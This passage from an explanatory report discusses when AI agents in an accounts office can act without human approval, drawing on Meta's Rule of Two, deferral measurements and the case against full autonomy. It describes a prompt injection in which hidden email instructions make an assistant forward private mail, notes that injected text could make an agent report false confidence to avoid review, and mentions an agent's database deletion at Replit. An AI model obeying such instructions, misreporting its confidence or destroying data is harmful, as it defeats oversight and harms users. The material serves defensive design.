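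The rule therefore gives no usable limit for high reliability, and it can also be too lenient. A three-minute refund is well within even the 17-minute limit, but GPT-5.5, a later model, failed about a fifth of its airline-service runs. The horizon is based mainly on software tasks, and length is a poor guide to the difficulty of jobs that take a few minutes. An office that can run its own trial should rely on that instead.

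The rule works better as a warning against long tasks. On the same curves, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour reconciliation only about 60% of the time, so someone should check its work.

Dividing the job into 20 shorter ones doesn't help by itself. If the risk of error is constant throughout the job, the chance that at least one part goes wrong is the same as before. Dividing it does help if a program can check the balance after each part and send a faulty part back, because one error then no longer spoils the whole reconciliation.

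### Meta's Rule of Two

The Rule of Two is a defence against prompt injection. In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide "another reliable means of validation". The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

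Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains hidden instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

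This reasoning is sound because it doesn't require the model to recognise the attack. But Meta supports it with hypothetical examples, not measurements, and taken literally, the rule would require supervision for almost all the routine work in an accounts office. A refund agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money. Even an agent that only matches invoices reads documents from outside, opens the ledger and changes it.

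The exception for other reliable validation offers a solution. Software that sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order limits the agent's outside actions, much as a list of trusted recipients limits the email assistant. This extends Meta's examples, and Meta is more cautious in the closest one, an imaginary travel assistant that needs a person to confirm every booking or deposit.

Another option is to have one agent read the invoice and fill in a form, and another pay from the form without seeing the invoice. Hidden instructions in the invoice text wouldn't reach the paying agent if the form accepted only numbers and dates. But the form would also accept a thief's account number, so the office would still need its list of approved accounts.

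Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many unsafe requests whichever display they saw, and Meta warns that users may confirm requests without checking them. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, such as the database deletion at Replit.

### Let the agent decide when to ask

An agent that asks only about doubtful cases would need much less human review. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft argued in a submission to a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Rules such as a spending limit can easily identify high-impact actions. Identifying uncertain ones depends on the agent's discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates its correct decisions from its mistakes.

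Rabanser and colleagues' results are the main reason to measure discrimination first. By the earlier estimate, GPT-5.5 would have to refer about three quarters of its airline tasks to be good enough on the rest. The agent with the highest success rate on GAIA spotted its own failures little better than chance. An office therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will be better at choosing what to refer.

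Discrimination is hardest to measure for the agents best suited to autonomy, because they make so few errors. An agent with a 1% error rate makes only about ten errors in 1,000 refunds. With so few errors, a measured discrimination of 0.8 could easily be off by 0.1 or more. The office should also record the agent's confidence before it acts, whereas the Princeton tests recorded it afterwards.

A simpler test is often enough. During the trial, the office can have the agent mark the refunds it would refer, then check a random sample of those it would keep. If the office finds no errors in a sample of 42, the upper bound on the error rate among the kept refunds is about 7%, regardless of how well the agent can tell its correct decisions from its errors. The office can also see from the share the agent would refer how much work would remain for clerks.

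No such test protects against an attacker, who could inject instructions that make the agent report high confidence and refer nothing to a person. Spending limits and lists of approved accounts therefore have to apply even when the agent reports high confidence.

### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents, mainly because risks to people increase as users give up more control. They were mostly concerned with agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, which is a much broader power than issuing refunds under $100.

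Their argument can still be applied to an accounts office. The statistics above all describe past behaviour, but models, suppliers and thieves keep changing. The break-even formula covers only the losses a firm has thought to count, and it has little reason to count its customers' losses. The office may also find it hard to restart review after stopping it. Mitchell argued in later work with Ghosh and Passi that overseeing agents can weaken the skills needed to oversee them. After three years of automatic refunds, the office may have nobody left who can judge a difficult one if a failed sample sends the work back to staff.

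Of these points, the loss of skill is the hardest to address with a spending limit. IMDA advises firms to maintain their employees' basic skills. An office could have clerks decide a tenth of its refunds from start to finish. That would reduce the savings, but it would give the office a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

On the other hand, unnecessary approval wastes money. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a week at $3 per review costs about $156,000 a year. If the agent gets 1% of the refunds wrong and clerks catch 70% of those errors, the office spends $3,000 a week to prevent $420 of losses. That wastes about $134,000 a year, which the office could spend on checking supplier payments properly.

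Requiring people to approve every action may also make them less careful with the important ones. In submissions to the US government, Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core weakness. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. A clerk who has just approved 200 correct refunds may struggle to notice one fraudulent payment. The companies have a commercial interest in requiring fewer approvals, but experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan provide independent evidence that reviewers approve many actions they should stop.

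IMDA suggests watching for low rejection rates and short response times as signs of rubber-stamping. Neither is conclusive, because a very accurate agent would also get few rejections. A better test is to plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

The case against needless approval is stronger for refunds with a low spending limit, because the possible loss per refund is small, the office can easily measure the error rate, and clerks can keep some of the work. Mitchell and colleagues' position is much more persuasive for an agent with broad access to banking, email and personnel files, because nobody could list the errors it might make, let alone count them. Having a person merely click "approve" on supplier payments satisfies neither Mitchell and colleagues nor those who oppose needless approval.

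### The accounts office

The table applies the six rules to three of the office's tasks. All three start at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. During the trial, a clerk approves every action. The tasks stay at level 4 after promotion because clerks still handle the exceptions, but the agent has full autonomy over the class of work in the last column.

| Task | Test for promotion | What the agent may then do alone |
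|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | No errors on one invoice from each of 60 suppliers | Post invoices that agree with the order and delivery note |
| Small refunds | No errors in 210 requests drawn at random over four weeks | Decide requests up to $100 that the written policy covers, and refund only the original card |
| Supplier payments | No errors in 700 payments, with a one-day hold and a program that checks each one | Release payments below a set limit to established accounts |

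Invoice matching comes first because clerks can correct a wrong match before the payment run. If a correction costs $20, the break-even error rate is 21%, and 14 checks without an error would be enough. The office should ask for more because some wrong matches will reach the payment run and errors tend to cluster by supplier. If checks across 60 suppliers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. When a supplier changes its invoice layout, its matches need approval again until a clerk has checked the new layout. Where invoices arrive as structured data, an ordinary program can match them without an agent.

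The refund test requires 210 clean checks instead of 42 because it counts the customer's loss as well as the firm's. In the earlier example, a wrongly refused refund costs the two of them $300 in total, so the break-even error rate is 1.4%. An agent that errs once in 500 requests has about a one-in-three chance of failing the test. To lower that chance, the office could decide in advance to check 332 requests and allow one error. After promotion, a clerk grades 25 requests a week. If the office later raises the limit from $100 to $500, it should start a new trial, because each error could then cost more.

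The one-day hold makes a trial practical for supplier payments. It reduces the average loss to $1,000, which lowers the number of clean checks required from 3,500 to 700 and shortens the trial from 35 weeks to seven. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 payments would have about an even chance of passing. If the errors cluster by supplier, the trial needs more payments or more suppliers. The agent also has to pass an attack test, because a clean record with honest suppliers is not evidence of how it would handle fraud.

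The agent never changes a supplier's bank details, however good its record. A person phones the supplier to confirm any change, and if nobody is available to call, the payment waits.

The office should also increase autonomy for one task at a time. The payment agent relies on the matched invoices, so if the office stops approving matches halfway through the payment trial, the process has changed and the count of clean payments goes back to zero.
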